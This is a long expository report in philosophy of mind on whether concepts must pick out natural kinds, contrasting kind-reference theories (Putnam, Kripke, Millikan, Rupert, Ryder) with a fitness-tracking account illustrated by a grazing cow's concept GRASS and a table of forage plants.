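# Whether concepts need to pick out natural kinds

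## Concepts, content and natural kinds

A concept is, roughly, whatever allows a thinker to treat many different things as things of one sort. Someone with the concept WATER can recognise water in a glass and in a lake, and can apply to the lake what they learned from the glass. Philosophers disagree about what makes such a concept a good one. Many hold that concepts like WATER and GRASS refer to natural kinds, groupings that exist whether or not anyone classifies things that way, and that using such a concept correctly means applying it to members of its kind. Their opponents, who defend the fitness-tracking account, hold that a concept is a skill for dealing with things and should be judged by how well its use serves the creature that has it.

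A grazing cow eats some plants and passes over others, and so treats the plants it eats as alike. Suppose some state of its brain does this sorting, and call that state its concept GRASS. If the state must match a natural kind to be correct, and that kind is the botanist's grass family, then a cow that eats clover has made a mistake, however well the clover feeds it, because clover belongs to the bean family. If the state has no kind to match, it is hard to see why eating the clover would be a mistake.

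### Concept, content, extension

In this report, a concept is a mental capacity or representation by which a thinker treats different things as the same for some purpose. A person who hangs the car key and the door key on the same hook is using a concept KEY. (Capitals name the concept, and ordinary letters name the things.) The content of a mental state is what the state is about, or what it represents as being the case. When someone sniffs a carton and thinks that the milk has turned, the content of the thought is that the milk has turned. The extension of a concept is everything the concept correctly applies to, so the extension of MUG is every mug there is. Misrepresentation occurs when a state represents something as being so and it is not, as when somebody wakes at night and takes the dressing gown on the door for an intruder.

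A concept's extension can't simply be whatever the thinker applies the concept to. The sleeper who applied INTRUDER to a dressing gown made an error only because dressing gowns are not in the extension of INTRUDER. The entry on concepts in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science traces a common confusion here to the phrase "pick out". In one sense, a concept picks out the things it refers to. In another, a thinker uses the concept to pick out things by judging that they are Xs, and such judgments can be wrong, even systematically. For example, a person who believes that arthritis occurs in the muscles still has a concept of arthritis, which is a disease of the joints. The entry therefore separates a concept from the thinker's conception, the stored information (typical features, remembered examples, bits of theory) that the thinker relies on when sorting things. Whether concepts need to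 pick out natural kinds is a question about reference, so listing what people believe about water or grass doesn't answer it.

Whether a cow has concepts at all depends partly on how the word is used. Many theorists reserve it for representations that can be used in deliberate thought and recombined freely, so that anyone who can think that the dog is wet and the cat is asleep can also think that the cat is wet. Researchers on animal behaviour often require less, for instance that an animal's responses generalise across a whole category. The definition above follows this looser usage. The stricter usage might exclude the cow by stipulation, but the dispute about what its brain state has to match would remain, whatever that state was called.

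### Three views of what concepts are

Most cognitive scientists take concepts to be mental representations, the parts from which thoughts are built. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) gives the example of Sue, who believes that Dave is taller than Cathy and that Cathy is taller than Ben. Together, these beliefs cause her to believe that Dave is taller than Ben. On this view, her beliefs are structures made of symbols such as DAVE and TALLER, and those symbols are concepts. Defenders argue that the view explains how people can think an unlimited number of new thoughts, since they can combine a stock of parts in different ways. It also explains how reasoning can be a physical process, since symbols realised in a brain can cause one another. Daniel Dennett objected that people believe many things without ever forming the matching symbols. For example, most people believe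 that zebras in the wild don't wear overcoats, though hardly anyone has thought about it.

Philosophers influenced by Ludwig Wittgenstein say that a concept is an ability. On this view, having the concept CAT means being able to tell cats from other things and to draw certain inferences about them. Michael Dummett supported this view with a regress argument. If understanding the word "cat" consisted in some mental item coming to mind, one would still have to explain what makes that item stand for cats, and appealing to a second item would only raise the same question. Critics answer that the ability itself needs explaining, and that the best explanation involves inner representations and processes. They add that the ability view does little to explain how people can think so many new thoughts.

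A third group identifies concepts with abstract meanings, usually with what Gottlob Frege called senses, which are ways of presenting a thing. "George Orwell" and "Eric Blair" name one man, yet a reader can learn something from being told that Orwell was Blair, so the names must differ in sense. Christopher Peacocke, who defends a view of this type, points out that there may be concepts nobody will ever acquire, because the sun will expand and end human life first. This is a difficulty for the view that concepts are items in people's minds, though the usual reply is that a type of representation can exist without any instances. Identifying concepts with senses makes it hard to explain how thinkers have access to them, since abstract objects have no causes or effects, and "grasping" a sense is a metaphor for a relation that still needs an account.

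The parties disagree about how to explain thinking, and separate labels for representations (concepts-1), abilities (concepts-2) and senses (concepts-3) would not resolve it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy rejects treating the dispute as merely verbal, because the same relabeling would reduce the disagreement between biologists and creationists about human origins to a choice between "human-1" and "human-2".

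The definition used here covers both representations and abilities. It excludes abstract meanings because what matters is something in the creature that can guide what it does. The definition is deliberately neutral between representations and abilities, since choosing one would partly determine the answer. A representation can be accurate or inaccurate, so anyone who starts from representations will look for something in the world for them to be accurate about, and natural kinds are an obvious candidate. An ability is exercised well or badly, and the standard for doing something well usually comes from the purpose of doing it. The choice would not fully settle the question, however, because an ability can have a fixed target and a representation might owe its content to its usefulness.

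### What makes a kind natural

The word "natural" misleads people. In the 2023 survey *Natural Kinds*, Khalidi prefers John Stuart Mill's term "real kinds", because the intended contrast is with arbitrary groupings, not artificial ones. Flowering plants are a real kind, for example, while plants with pink flowers are an arbitrary grouping. Many philosophers also accept money and canoes as candidates, although nothing would be money if people did not treat it as money. In such cases, whether the members have much in common once they exist must not depend on us.

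The usual test for a natural kind is projectibility, a notion from Nelson Goodman. A predicate P is projectible relative to another predicate Q when one can legitimately infer, from the fact that something is P, that it is Q. One can infer "this melts at 1560 K" from "this is beryllium", and the inference holds for beryllium in general. Only trivialities follow from "this has a mass of one kilogram", such as that it has a mass of less than two kilograms. Categories are projectible because certain properties cluster, so that finding some of them is evidence for the rest. Theories of natural kinds differ over what the clustering consists in and what sustains it.

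Essentialists hold that each kind has an essence. In the full version of the doctrine, an essence is a set of properties that all and only the kind's members have, in every possible world where the kind exists. These properties are intrinsic to the members and lie in their microscopic structure. For example, an atom is gold if and only if it has atomic number 79, meaning 79 protons in its nucleus. A kind of this sort is also a class, which is a grouping defined by properties that all and only its members have. But not every class is a kind of this sort. Things with a mass of one kilogram form a class, but they share nothing worth calling an essence.

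Grass fits this account poorly. Biologists have not found a microscopic property that defines a living species the way atomic number defines gold, and grass is a family of many species, from lawn grasses to wheat and bamboo. Khalidi reports two responses to the problem as it arises for species. Some essentialists conclude that species are not natural kinds, and by the same reasoning there would be no kind "grass" for the cow's state to match. Others no longer require the essence to be intrinsic and accept descent instead. Grass would then be all and only the plants descended from a certain ancestral stock. A meadow plant with different ancestry would not be grass even if it looked, tasted and nourished exactly like grass, yet it would be odd to say that a cow made a mistake by eating it.

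Richard Boyd proposed an alternative in 1989, usually known as the homeostatic property cluster theory. Members of a property cluster kind share many properties, but no single property is essential, and there may be no rule about how many a member needs. The cluster is not a coincidence, because a causal mechanism regularly produces those properties together. Other philosophers don't require a mechanism, only that the clustered properties be causally connected in some way.

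Grass is a natural kind on Boyd's account. Narrow leaves that sheathe the stem, growth from near the base and wind-pollinated flowers tend to occur together because of inheritance and shared patterns of development. Bamboo counts as grass despite its woody stems. The kind has a vague boundary, however. If a plant only needs enough of these properties to be grass, it may be indefinite whether some plants are grass, and so whether a cow that classed them as grass was right.

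Both sorts of kinds differ from populations, which are groups of varying individuals tied together by place, descent or interaction, with no defining property. The herring in one fjord are a population, and so are the grasses in one meadow when considered as plants that interbreed and compete for light. Some philosophers of biology think that concepts of living things are really about populations.

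John Dupré accepts that kinds are real but denies that there is one correct set of them, a position he calls promiscuous realism. Robert Wilson, in *Promiscuous Realism*, argued that Dupré's case, which rests on debates about biological species, does not defeat the more unified views, and that an integrative conception of species remains a real alternative. In a reply with the same main title, Dupré (1996) grants that evolutionary, ecological and morphological facts are connected, but argues that there is no good reason to expect them to yield identical groupings.

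If Dupré is right, "grass" could refer to any of several kinds. One is the botanist's family. Ecologists often group grasses with sedges and rushes, which look and grow much like them, and a farmer may care about plants that make good pasture, including clover. Each grouping supports predictions that the others don't. The cow's state could match any of these kinds, so something besides their existence has to determine which one it refers to and what counts as a mistake. When clover triggers the state, for example, the cow is mistaken by the botanist's grouping but correct by the farmer's.

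Anti-realists go further and deny that any grouping belongs to nature. Khalidi illustrates their view with a butcher's diagram. American and British butchers cut a cow along different lines, and it would be silly for either to claim to have found the true joints. If all classification works this way, no concept picks out a natural kind, and correctness must depend on something else. Anti-realists then have to explain why some categories are so much more useful than others, a challenge raised in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's entry on natural kinds.

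### Function and fitness

On the fitness-tracking account, a concept's correctness depends on what the concept does for its owner. Discussions of this account mix up two biological notions, fitness and selected function. Fitness is how well an organism is equipped to survive and reproduce in its surroundings, compared with others of its sort. A selected function is the effect for which natural selection, learning or training kept a trait or mechanism. Hearts exist because they pump blood, so pumping is their function, and the thumping noise they make is a by-product. Function depends on a trait's history, whereas fitness depends on present circumstances, so a trait can keep its selected function when it no longer improves fitness. For example, a taste for sugar that helped people's ancestors may harm someone who can easily get sweet food.

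Both sides can appeal to selected functions. Ruth Millikan uses a history of selection or learning to explain how a concept comes to refer to something in the world. On her account, a concept refers to Xs because acting on Xs stabilised the behaviour the concept guides. Appealing to usefulness therefore doesn't by itself count against natural kinds.

### Whether concepts are themselves a natural kind

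A separate debate, with a confusingly similar name, concerns whether concepts themselves form a natural kind for psychology, as gold does for chemistry. Machery (2009), in his précis of *Doing without Concepts*, argues that they do not. By a concept of dogs he means the body of information about dogs that a person retrieves from long-term memory by default when classifying, reasoning and so on. He claims that people typically have at least three such bodies of information: a prototype (what dogs are typically like), a set of exemplars (Fido, Rover) and a theory (what causes dogs to be as they are). These differ in what they store and in the processes that use them, and otherwise have little of scientific interest in common. As tentative evidence that they are separate concepts and not parts of one, he cites a study with Selja Seppälä in which between 20% and 80% of participants, depending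 on the sentences, accepted both halves of pairs such as "in a sense, tomatoes are a fruit" and "in a sense, tomatoes are not a fruit". He concludes that psychologists would probably do better to drop the word "concept". Weiskopf (2020), in *The theoretical indispensability of concepts*, thinks the same evidence supports keeping the word and recognising several types of concept. Löhr (2023), in *Are concepts a natural kind?*, rejects the restriction to information retrieved by default, and argues that what matters is how pieces of information are connected in memory, where prototypes, exemplars and theories do not relevantly differ. Whether concepts form a natural kind is independent of whether the cow's concept GRASS picks one out in the meadow.

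## The case that concepts refer to kinds in the world

In 1975 Hilary Planet Putnam asked readers to imagine a planet, Twin Earth, that is just like Earth except for the clear liquid in its lakes and taps. The liquid looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical make-up, which Putnam abbreviated as XYZ. A woman on Earth and her counterpart on Twin Earth, both living before anyone knew that water is H2O, believe the same things about how the liquid in their lakes looks, tastes and behaves. Putnam held that they still refer to different liquids when they say "water", and that the woman from Earth would be wrong if she visited Twin Earth and called the XYZ there water. Nothing inside the two women explains the difference in what they refer to, so it must come from the liquids around them.

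The two women could not really be duplicates, because human bodies contain a lot of water. Segal's version in *Reference, Causal Powers, Externalist Intuitions and Unicorns* avoids this problem. Mathilda, who lives in 1250, is fairly good at recognising nightingales. On Twin Earth there are birds that look just like nightingales but have different genes and no ancestors in common with them. On Putnam's account, if Mathilda met one of these birds and called it a nightingale, she would be saying something false, even though the science needed to discover her mistake was centuries away. Segal thinks this verdict is wrong, and he sets out the account in order to attack it.

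Saul Kripke reached a similar view by considering proper names. Many philosophers had thought that a name refers to whoever fits the description that speakers associate with it. Kripke argued that people can refer to someone they know very little about, or are badly wrong about, because the name has come down to them through a chain of speakers that began when somebody named that person. In Segal's example, an archaeologist called Lara reads on a papyrus about a priestess called Nefertoti. Lara's word refers to the priestess because the scribe got the name, through others, from people who knew the priestess. If a modern forger had made up the name, and it happened to match a real priestess's, Lara would have had the same thoughts and gone on the same dig, but her word would not have referred to that priestess.

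Kripke extended the idea to kinds. In his model, someone points at some samples and stipulates that "gold" is the substance that all or nearly all of them are made of. Jylkkä (2008), in *Concepts and Reference*, describes two sorts of case that favour this model over theories based on descriptions. First, gold turns to gas when it is hot enough, and although the gas is not yellow, shiny or malleable, it still seems right to call it gold. Second, suppose that something in the atmosphere had deceived everyone and gold was really green and murky. If "gold" referred to whatever is yellow and shiny, people might never have been talking about anything. On Kripke's model, they were talking about gold all along but were wrong about its colour.

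These cases make it plausible that some words work this way, but they don't explain what happens in the mind of someone who uses them. Millikan (1998), in *A common structure for concepts of individuals, stuffs, and real kinds*, complains that Putnam and Kripke left this obscure. Pointing at a sample can't be enough, since every sample belongs to many kinds. A lump of gold is also a lump of metal, and a kangaroo is also a mammal. Michael Devitt and Kim Sterelny called this the qua problem and proposed that the speaker has some description in mind that narrows the choice. But then the concepts in that description need to get their reference from somewhere too.

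### Learning from one sample to the next

Another argument for kinds starts from learning rather than from intuitions about words. W. V. Quine observed that induction works only when things are grouped in the right way, and asked why people's innate sense of similarity should be good enough for it to work. Hilary Kornblith answered that properties cluster in nature and that human minds are suited to finding the clusters.

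Millikan's *Thoughts of Real Kinds* uses the same idea to explain why some categories are projectible and others are not. Finding that one red triangular object is sweet gives no reason to expect the next one to be sweet. A veterinary student, however, can learn an enormous amount from some dogs that will probably hold for others, because dogs descend from dogs and inherit genes that have to work together. If members of a group had no such reason to be alike, any successful induction over the group would be luck.

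The argument from here to reference has four steps:

1. People often learn something from one sample and apply it successfully to others.
2. They succeed too often for this to be luck, so something must make the samples alike.
3. Samples that are alike for a reason belong to a real kind.
4. So the concept that carries the knowledge from one sample to the next refers to that kind.

The third step is close to a definition of what Millikan means by a real kind, but the fourth needs defending. The first three show that a useful concept and a real kind overlap in the cases where the thinker has learned something. But a concept's extension also includes things the thinker has never met and excludes things she wrongly applies it to, and the concept's usefulness so far does not settle which things these are. For example, a child who has learned a lot from pet cats has met members of three kinds (domestic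 cats, the cat family and mammals), and what she knows will hold to some degree for all of them.

Ryder (2006), in *On thinking of kinds*, raises a harder difficulty. The concept WATER has been useful to people because water is clear, liquid and drinkable, and XYZ has those properties too. A kind is different from the few of its properties that happen to have helped someone, so WATER might refer to anything clear, liquid and drinkable instead of to the kind. In that case, the woman from Earth was right about her glass on Twin Earth.

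The best defence of the fourth step is based on how learning goes wrong. Suppose somebody confuses two species of mushroom that look the same, and stores what they learn about either under one concept. They learn from one mushroom that the species grows under birches, and from another that it keeps well when dried. Some of their beliefs will then fail when applied to the other species, because the two sets of facts have different causes. If the concept refers to one of the species, or confuses two, that explains why some new beliefs make the person's knowledge less reliable and others improve it. This is an inference to the best explanation, so a better explanation could still replace it.

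The argument from induction also depends on the thinker using the concept to accumulate knowledge. A frog that only snaps at small dark moving things isn't building up knowledge of flies. It just needs to respond to whatever is usually worth swallowing, and a few surface properties are enough for that. The same goes for any concept that serves a single purpose, including human ones. Someone who wants something to stand on while changing a light bulb doesn't need the suitable objects to have anything else in common. The argument is therefore strong for concepts under which a thinker collects an open-ended range of facts, and it gets weaker as the range narrows.

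### A capacity for keeping track

Millikan applies the argument to much more than kinds. She borrows Aristotle's word "substance" for anything about which we can learn something in one encounter that will hold in others, as long as there is a reason why it holds. Ice and individual people are both substances in this sense. Someone who slips on a frozen puddle learns that ice is slippery and can rely on that next winter. Someone who discovers that Xavier knows Greek can rely on that the next time they see him. Remembering that Xavier was asleep or that the ice was cubical is no use, since facts like these don't hold from one encounter to the next. Millikan therefore thinks that concepts of kinds and concepts of individuals have the same basic structure. To think of something as a mouse is to identify it again, much as a baby identifies its mother, without using a list of mouse properties.

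Millikan's real kinds include chemical compounds and species. She calls species historical kinds because their members are alike largely through descent. Chairs are also a real kind, though they appear in no scientific law. They are alike because they have to fit human bodies, which are themselves alike, and because people who make chairs copy earlier ones. A kind is richer the more inferences it supports and the more reliable those inferences are.

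A person can have a concept of a kind without knowing why its members are alike. Millikan mainly objects that earlier theories put the structure of the object into the mind of the person thinking about it. She argues that people grasp a substance by knowing how to use it to gather information, not by knowing what holds it together. She finds support in how children learn to talk. Between about eighteen months and two years, they pick up dozens of names for things such as milk, juice and particular people, while words for colours and sizes come later and more slowly. If the concept MILK were made of concepts like WHITE and LIQUID, we would expect children to learn these words in the opposite order. This evidence is suggestive at best, since a child who can't yet say "white" may still be able to respond to whiteness.

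She defines the concept of a substance as a capacity to represent that substance in thought in order to gather and store information, draw inferences and eventually act. Such capacities also have biological functions, and Ryder credits her with two: building up information about substances and applying what has already been gathered. So in the dispute with the fitness-tracking account, neither the claim that concepts are skills nor the claim that they are useful counts against her view.

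A skill can be directed at one specific thing. A shepherd may be able to recognise a particular ewe, and may have this skill only because it is useful to him. If he picks out her twin sister instead, he has failed to exercise the skill properly, even if the twin gives just as much milk. Millikan differs from the fitness-tracking account over whether a concept's function is to keep track of one kind, or whether this just tends to happen when a concept serves its owner well. Her full answer relies on consumers, the mechanisms that use a representation to guide what happens next.

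### The kind that triggers a concept most efficiently

Rupert (1999), in *The Best Test Theory of Extension*, tries to explain reference in terms of causes, without assigning each concept a biological function. The simplest causal theory, on which a concept refers to whatever causes a person to use it, makes mistakes impossible. If a cow on a dark night caused someone to think HORSE, the cow would belong to the concept's extension, and the person would be right. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem because HORSE would refer to horses or cows.

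Rupert's solution is to compare how efficiently different kinds cause the concept. Each natural kind has a success rate for a given concept in a given person:

success rate = (occasions on which members of the kind caused that concept) ÷ (occasions on which members of the kind caused any concept at all)

A concept refers to the kind with the highest success rate, which is the number of times the kind has caused someone to think of the concept, divided by the number of times it has caused them to think anything. Suppose horses have caused Ann to think something on 200 occasions, and HORSE was among her thoughts on 198 of them. The success rate of horses is 0.99. Cows have caused her to think something on 500 occasions, and HORSE was among her thoughts on 5 of them, all at night. The success rate of cows is 0.01, so HORSE refers to horses, and Ann was mistaken on the 5 occasions when she applied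 it to cows.

Most of Ann's thoughts about horses may have nothing to do with a horse being there. Rupert supposes that perhaps 5% of his own are due to actual horses, and the rest to conversation or his own trains of thought. This makes no difference, because the theory calculates the rate for horses from the thoughts that horses cause. The winning rate doesn't have to be high, only clearly higher than any other. The theory also deals with the qua problem. Tigers are mammals, but mammals in general cause people to think of many things besides tigers, so their rate for TIGER is low. And since Rupert stipulates a rate of zero for any kind that has never caused the person to think anything, the theory rules out XYZ for people who have never left Earth.

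However, the grouping made up of horses plus cows at night that look like horses has a slightly higher rate than horses alone. Its members have caused Ann to think something on 205 occasions, and HORSE on 203 of them. "Horses in good light" would probably have an even higher rate. Rupert excludes these groupings by a rule that only natural kinds can compete. He defends the rule on the grounds that no natural science uses the grouping "horses or cows at night", and that psychology explains more when psychologists assume that people's kind concepts refer to uniform kinds.

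Those are fair reasons for someone who wants to know how kind concepts get their particular extensions. But because Rupert's rule allows only kinds as candidates, his theory can't be evidence that concepts refer to kinds. Ryder objects to such restrictions in general. He argues that a theory of content should help explain why people find some categories natural and others bizarre, which it can't do if it excludes the bizarre ones in advance. Allowing only scientific kinds also leaves out much of what people think about.

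Rupert also responds to Peter Godfrey-Smith, who gives usefulness a larger role. Godfrey-Smith pointed out that the best way to use an inner state depends on the consequences of errors. A hungry animal that risks nothing by attacking the wrong prey should attack at the slightest sign, while one whose prey resembles its predators should wait until it is nearly certain. He proposed that a state refers to the things in response to which the animal uses it optimally, given those consequences. Rupert replies that this assumes a fixed link between having the state and doing something. People who think HORSE may go on to do almost anything, and what they do is often far from optimal, so the thought can't be assigned a single benefit or harm. This is a good reply about people, and Rupert admits to misgivings about using animal examples at all. But it doesn't rule out Godfrey-Smith's proposal for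 creatures whose inner states lead straight to action.

It is unclear how much Rupert's principle covers, even for people. He restricts it to simple mental symbols whose reference the thinker hasn't settled by any intention, and he doubts that an adult's HORSE or TIGER is one of these. His best candidate is whatever symbol an infant uses for objects in general. Other principles would have to explain how people get from that symbol to concepts such as HORSE.

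### Brain cells that tune to hidden causes

Ryder assumes that some concepts, such as WATER, refer to kinds, and looks for a brain mechanism that could make this possible. He focuses on pyramidal cells, which make up 70% to 80% of the neurons in the cerebral cortex. Each cell receives signals through several tree-like branches called principal dendrites, which all contribute to its output. Ryder and the neuroscientist Oleg Favorov suggested that each dendrite keeps adjusting its connections until it contributes as much as the others. They call this the SINBAD theory, for a "set of interacting backpropagating dendrites".

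Suppose a cell has two dendrites, one that gets a signal whenever a green ball is present and another that gets a signal whenever a whistle sounds. If both happen at once, each dendrite might contribute 40 units to an output of 80, and nothing changes. But the next time there may be a ball and no whistle, in which case the first dendrite contributes the whole output and so weakens its connection to the ball signal. Because balls and whistles are unrelated, these signals can never keep the dendrites' contributions equal for long, and the connections fade.

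If the first dendrite also receives a signal for beaks and the second receives one for feathers, these connections get stronger, because beaks and feathers do go together. Eventually the cell fires when there is a bird. Beaks and feathers go together because birds share an evolutionary history. Ryder calls whatever lies behind such a pattern a source of correlation, and he claims that cells of this type tend to tune themselves to sources of correlation. Real dendrites can have thousands of inputs, many of them from other cells that have already tuned themselves this way. A cell tuned to tigers could therefore fire at a twitching tail or a footprint, with no tiger in view.

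Tuning alone doesn't determine what a cell represents, because a cell can also fire in response to the wrong thing. Ryder compares this to a machine that takes a mould of any object it encounters and makes a small model from it. If the machine moulds a certain aeroplane, the result is a model of that aeroplane, even if it fits another equally well. If a rock falls in through the exit and leaves a lump on the wing, the result is a bad model of the aeroplane, not a model of the rock. To know what a model represents, one has to know how the machine is meant to work and what went through it.

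He treats the cortex as a model-building machine designed by evolution. Suppose a cell has been tuning to cats, and one day a dog that looks like a cat makes it fire. Three of its dendrites match and two don't, and one of those two shifts its connections slightly towards dogs. Later encounters with cats reverse the shift. The cell represents cats, because cats explain how well its dendrites now match, while the dog only interfered with the matching. More encounters with dogs could have changed this. The cell would represent dogs if they alone came to explain the match, and would be confused between cats and dogs if both did.

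This gives Ryder an answer to his own question about WATER. He argues that evolution kept the mechanism because properties with a common cause can be predicted from one another in many ways, so a brain that tracks the cause can fill in whatever its senses miss. On this view, the fact that something is a kind, and not just a collection of useful properties, affected selection. Psychologists' findings on learning fit this idea. People are poor at noticing that two features go together unless the features are striking and the link is nearly perfect, but they become very sensitive to such patterns when many features go together.

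If Ryder is right about the brain, a mechanism explains why concepts refer to the kinds that are useful for learning, and he does not need Rupert's rule about which groupings may compete. But his account of the brain is tentative. He offers the rule for dendrites as one plausible answer to an open question, and he infers why evolution favoured it from how useful it would be. Ryder's sources of correlation also include coins and Halloween, so his theory, like Millikan's, supports reference to real kinds in a broad sense that gives no special place to the kinds of chemistry or biology.

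### How people use words for kinds

Psychologists have tested whether ordinary people use kind terms as Putnam and Kripke supposed. In the 1980s Frank Keil told children about a raccoon that doctors had altered to look and smell like a skunk, and asked what the animal was now. The youngest tended to say it was a skunk. Older children mostly insisted it was still a raccoon, although they readily agreed that a coffeepot could be made into a bird feeder. So by the middle of primary school, children seem to think that what kind of animal something is depends on more than how it looks.

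Barbara Malt's 1994 study of the word "water" is evidence against this view. She asked people how much H2O they thought various liquids contained, and found that their answers didn't closely match which liquids people call water. For example, people thought that tea contained more H2O than swamp water, but they call only the swamp water "water". Whether people called a liquid water also depended on where it came from and what they did with it. A defender of Putnam can reply that tea is mostly water with something in it, and that we have a separate word for the mixture because we care about it. That may be true, but anyone who makes this reply concedes that the everyday use of "water" depends on people's interests as well as on chemistry.

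Jylkkä would accept both sorts of finding. He thinks a kind concept has two parts. One is a quick, fallible procedure for recognising things, based on typical features or remembered examples. The other is the belief that the things one usually recognises this way share some hidden structure, even if nobody knows what it is. This belief determines what the concept really applies to. With Henry Railo and Jussi Haukioja, he ran two experiments to test whether hidden structure alone determines what words like "cat" apply to, or whether such words have two senses. If all the cats in the world turned out to be robots, the first view implies that cats have existed all along and are robots, while the second implies that there is also a sense in which cats never existed. Jylkkä reports that the results favoured hidden structure, and the three criticised an earlier study by Nick Braisby and colleagues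 that had seemed to show the reverse.

Kevin Tobia, George Newman and Joshua Knobe (2020) presented Putnam's case to people in four experiments. Participants tended to say that the liquid on Twin Earth is water in one sense but not in another. If so, Putnam treated one of the ways people use the word as the only one.

Even clear evidence that hidden structure determines what people's concepts refer to would have limited bearing on concepts in general. On Jylkkä's account, a person's concept refers to a kind because the person believes there is a hidden structure to refer to. A creature without that belief would not refer to kinds in this way, however its brain sorted things. Millikan's and Ryder's accounts don't require the belief, so they can extend to animals, but questionnaires about water and cats do little to test them.

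Most people who answer such questions have been to school and know that water is H2O. Segal and the anthropologist Scott Atran therefore took a version of Putnam's case to Maya people in Yucatán, Mexico, whose thinking about animals is less influenced by science lessons. They described birds in a far-away land that look, move and sound exactly like the local chachalacas but don't come from the same ancestors, and asked whether these were chachalacas. Twenty people said yes, 17 no and 4 maybe. Segal argues that anyone whose concept refers to a kind should answer "no" or "maybe", so he takes the 20 who said yes as evidence against Putnam and Kripke. But the other 21 gave answers that he says a follower of Putnam and Kripke would predict. This was a pilot study, and floods and hurricanes had made some of the data inaccessible, so Segal calls the result an anecdote and says it is not conclusive.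 Taken at face value, it looks more like the divided verdict that Tobia and his colleagues found than like support for either side.

### Whether psychology needs reference to kinds

Segal's main argument doesn't depend on the Maya answers. He thinks that psychologists can explain what people do without supposing that everyday concepts of liquids, plants and animals refer to kinds, but he treats names differently. Lara digs near Luxor and finds the remains of the priestess Nefertoti. It would be very odd if the woman she found were the one her word referred to only by accident. People's use of the name left records that led Lara to the place, and Segal says that she has a "cognitive grip" on Nefertoti as a result.

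He denies that people have a grip of this sort on most natural kinds. They are good at recognising the same person again, but telling gold from fool's gold was so hard that Archimedes became famous for working out how. People want to keep track of particular people for their own sake, but their interests in plants and animals vary, and sorting these into natural kinds often doesn't serve those interests. Outside science, nobody holds a naming ceremony for a kind. If someone did, those present would not know whether they were naming a subspecies, a species or a genus. And when scientists discover that a word has covered two kinds, speakers usually keep using it as before. For example, people still talk about civet cats, although civets do not belong to the cat family.

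Segal proposes that these concepts cover what he calls motleys, groups whose members belong together because of how people think, not because they share a hidden nature. His example is TREE. A dictionary defines a tree as a perennial plant with a woody, self-supporting trunk, and also includes similar plants with a tall single stem, such as palms. Someone on Twin Earth could have exactly the same concept. The word "unicorn" seems to have worked like this too. Segal found that a twelfth-century bestiary applied it to two quite different beasts, one the size of a kid and the other with a horse's body and an elephant's feet. Kripke had claimed, by contrast, that medieval people would have refused the name to an animal of another species that merely looked like a unicorn.

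The argument is convincing for TREE and UNICORN. It is weaker for the plants and animals that people know well, and Segal himself reports some of the evidence against it. Atran found that people who live close to nature, with little or no schooling in science, sort the larger plants and animals into groups that closely match those of biologists. They also believe that each plant or animal has an essence, passed from parent to offspring. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that people without science have little grasp of natural kinds. Segal answers that such essences are "heaven-sent" and not something a biologist could discover. This affects what people believe about a species but not how well they keep track of it, which is what the argument from induction is about.

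Accepting motleys also doesn't commit us to the fitness-tracking account, because what belongs to a motley depends on how people think, and people can think in ways that do them no good. Where Segal's argument succeeds, it removes natural kinds as the standard for concepts without making the thinker's survival the new standard.

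## The case that concepts are skills, and the example of the cow and GRASS

Defenders of the fitness-tracking account have to show that usefulness to the thinker can work as a standard for concepts, and the grazing cow gives them an easy case to start from. A cow has no use for botany. It needs to eat enough of the right plants and leave the harmful ones alone, and its brain only has to sort plants well enough for that. The argument from the cow has four premises and a conclusion:

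1. A concept is a computational skill. The cow's senses supply cues such as smell and leaf shape, its brain sorts the plant by those cues, the cow eats or moves on, and the results (nourishment or illness) adjust how it sorts plants next time.
2. The way to judge a skill is by what it achieves for its owner.
3. Natural selection rewarded the cow's ancestors, and learning rewards the cow, for dealing well with plants. Neither rewards correct taxonomy.
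4. The plants that are good for a cow to eat do not coincide with any botanical kind.
5. So a cow's concept GRASS can be in perfect order without matching any botanical kind.

"Computational" means only that the cow's brain turns information into a decision by a series of steps, as a program does. Premise 1 is therefore compatible with inner representations, unlike Dummett's view of concepts as abilities. The argument needs a brain state that does the sorting, because the dispute is about what that state has to match.

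Premise 2 fails for skills with a fixed target, like the shepherd's skill at recognising one ewe, and Millikan thinks that concepts are skills of that sort. Premise 3 therefore has to explain why the cow's skill has no botanical target. In the ancestors of sheep and cattle, selection probably favoured ways of choosing food that met each animal's needs while limiting the danger from predators and toxins, as Rutter (2010) describes in *Grazing preferences in sheep and cattle*. Getting the plant family right isn't one of these benefits, but it could have been a means to them. If eating well had depended on telling grasses from everything else, selection might have kept the cow's skill because it did that. Premise 4 is meant to rule this out, and it can be checked against real plants.

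### Grasses that harm cows and other plants that feed them

| Plant | In the grass family (Poaceae)? | Good for the cow to eat? |
|---|---|---|
| Perennial ryegrass | Yes | Yes |
| White clover | No, it is a legume | Yes, very nourishing, but too much can cause bloat |
| Sedge | No, it belongs to the sedge family | Often, though usually poorer feed than ryegrass |
| Tall fescue carrying a toxic fungus | Yes | No |
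| Young sorghum | Yes | No, it can release enough cyanide to kill |
| Bamboo | Yes | The leaves usually are |
| Artificial turf | No | No |

The two standards agree about ryegrass, bamboo and artificial turf. They disagree when a cow eats clover or sedge as grass, which is a botanical mistake but usually provides adequate food. They also disagree about infected fescue and young sorghum, which the cow correctly classifies as grass but which may poison it.

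Narrowing the botanical kind doesn't help, because even a cow that could identify every species perfectly would need to know more to tell which plants are safe to eat. Tall fescue is good feed without the fungus, but the fungus lives inside the plant, where a cow can't see it, and makes chemicals that constrict the animal's blood vessels. Sorghum is most dangerous when it is young or regrowing after drought or frost, and farmers routinely feed cattle the mature plant.

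The diet of cattle on open land also fits premise 4. *Breeders' knowledge on cattle fodder species preference in rangelands of Benin* lists 257 plants from 54 families that cattle there eat, of which only 57 are grasses and 76 are legumes. Grazers do eat the less familiar grasses too. *An ethnobiological study on traditional knowledge associated with black-boned sheep (Ovis aries)* names *Yushania*, a genus of bamboo, among the main forage plants of a sheep breed in Yunnan, China.

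A cow judged by usefulness can still be wrong about what to eat. *Do Poisonous Plants in Pastures Communicate Their Toxicity?*, a review of poisoning cases, includes a report that the smell of *Cicuta virosa*, a highly poisonous marsh plant, attracts cattle and that they like its taste. A cow that follows the smell has sorted the plant badly by the fitness standard. The review also covers poisonings involving yellow oat grass, which is a true grass.

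Premise 4 is therefore true, but the conclusion only concerns botanical kinds. On Dupré's view, the cow's concept could still refer to a real kind, namely forage, the plants that nourish cattle. The obvious reply is that these plants form a group because of their effect on cows, so anyone who calls forage a natural kind concedes most of the fitness-tracking account. Forage is certainly a thin kind by the usual test, since clover, sedge and bamboo leaves all have to be digestible and fairly free of poison, but little else about one can be inferred from the others.

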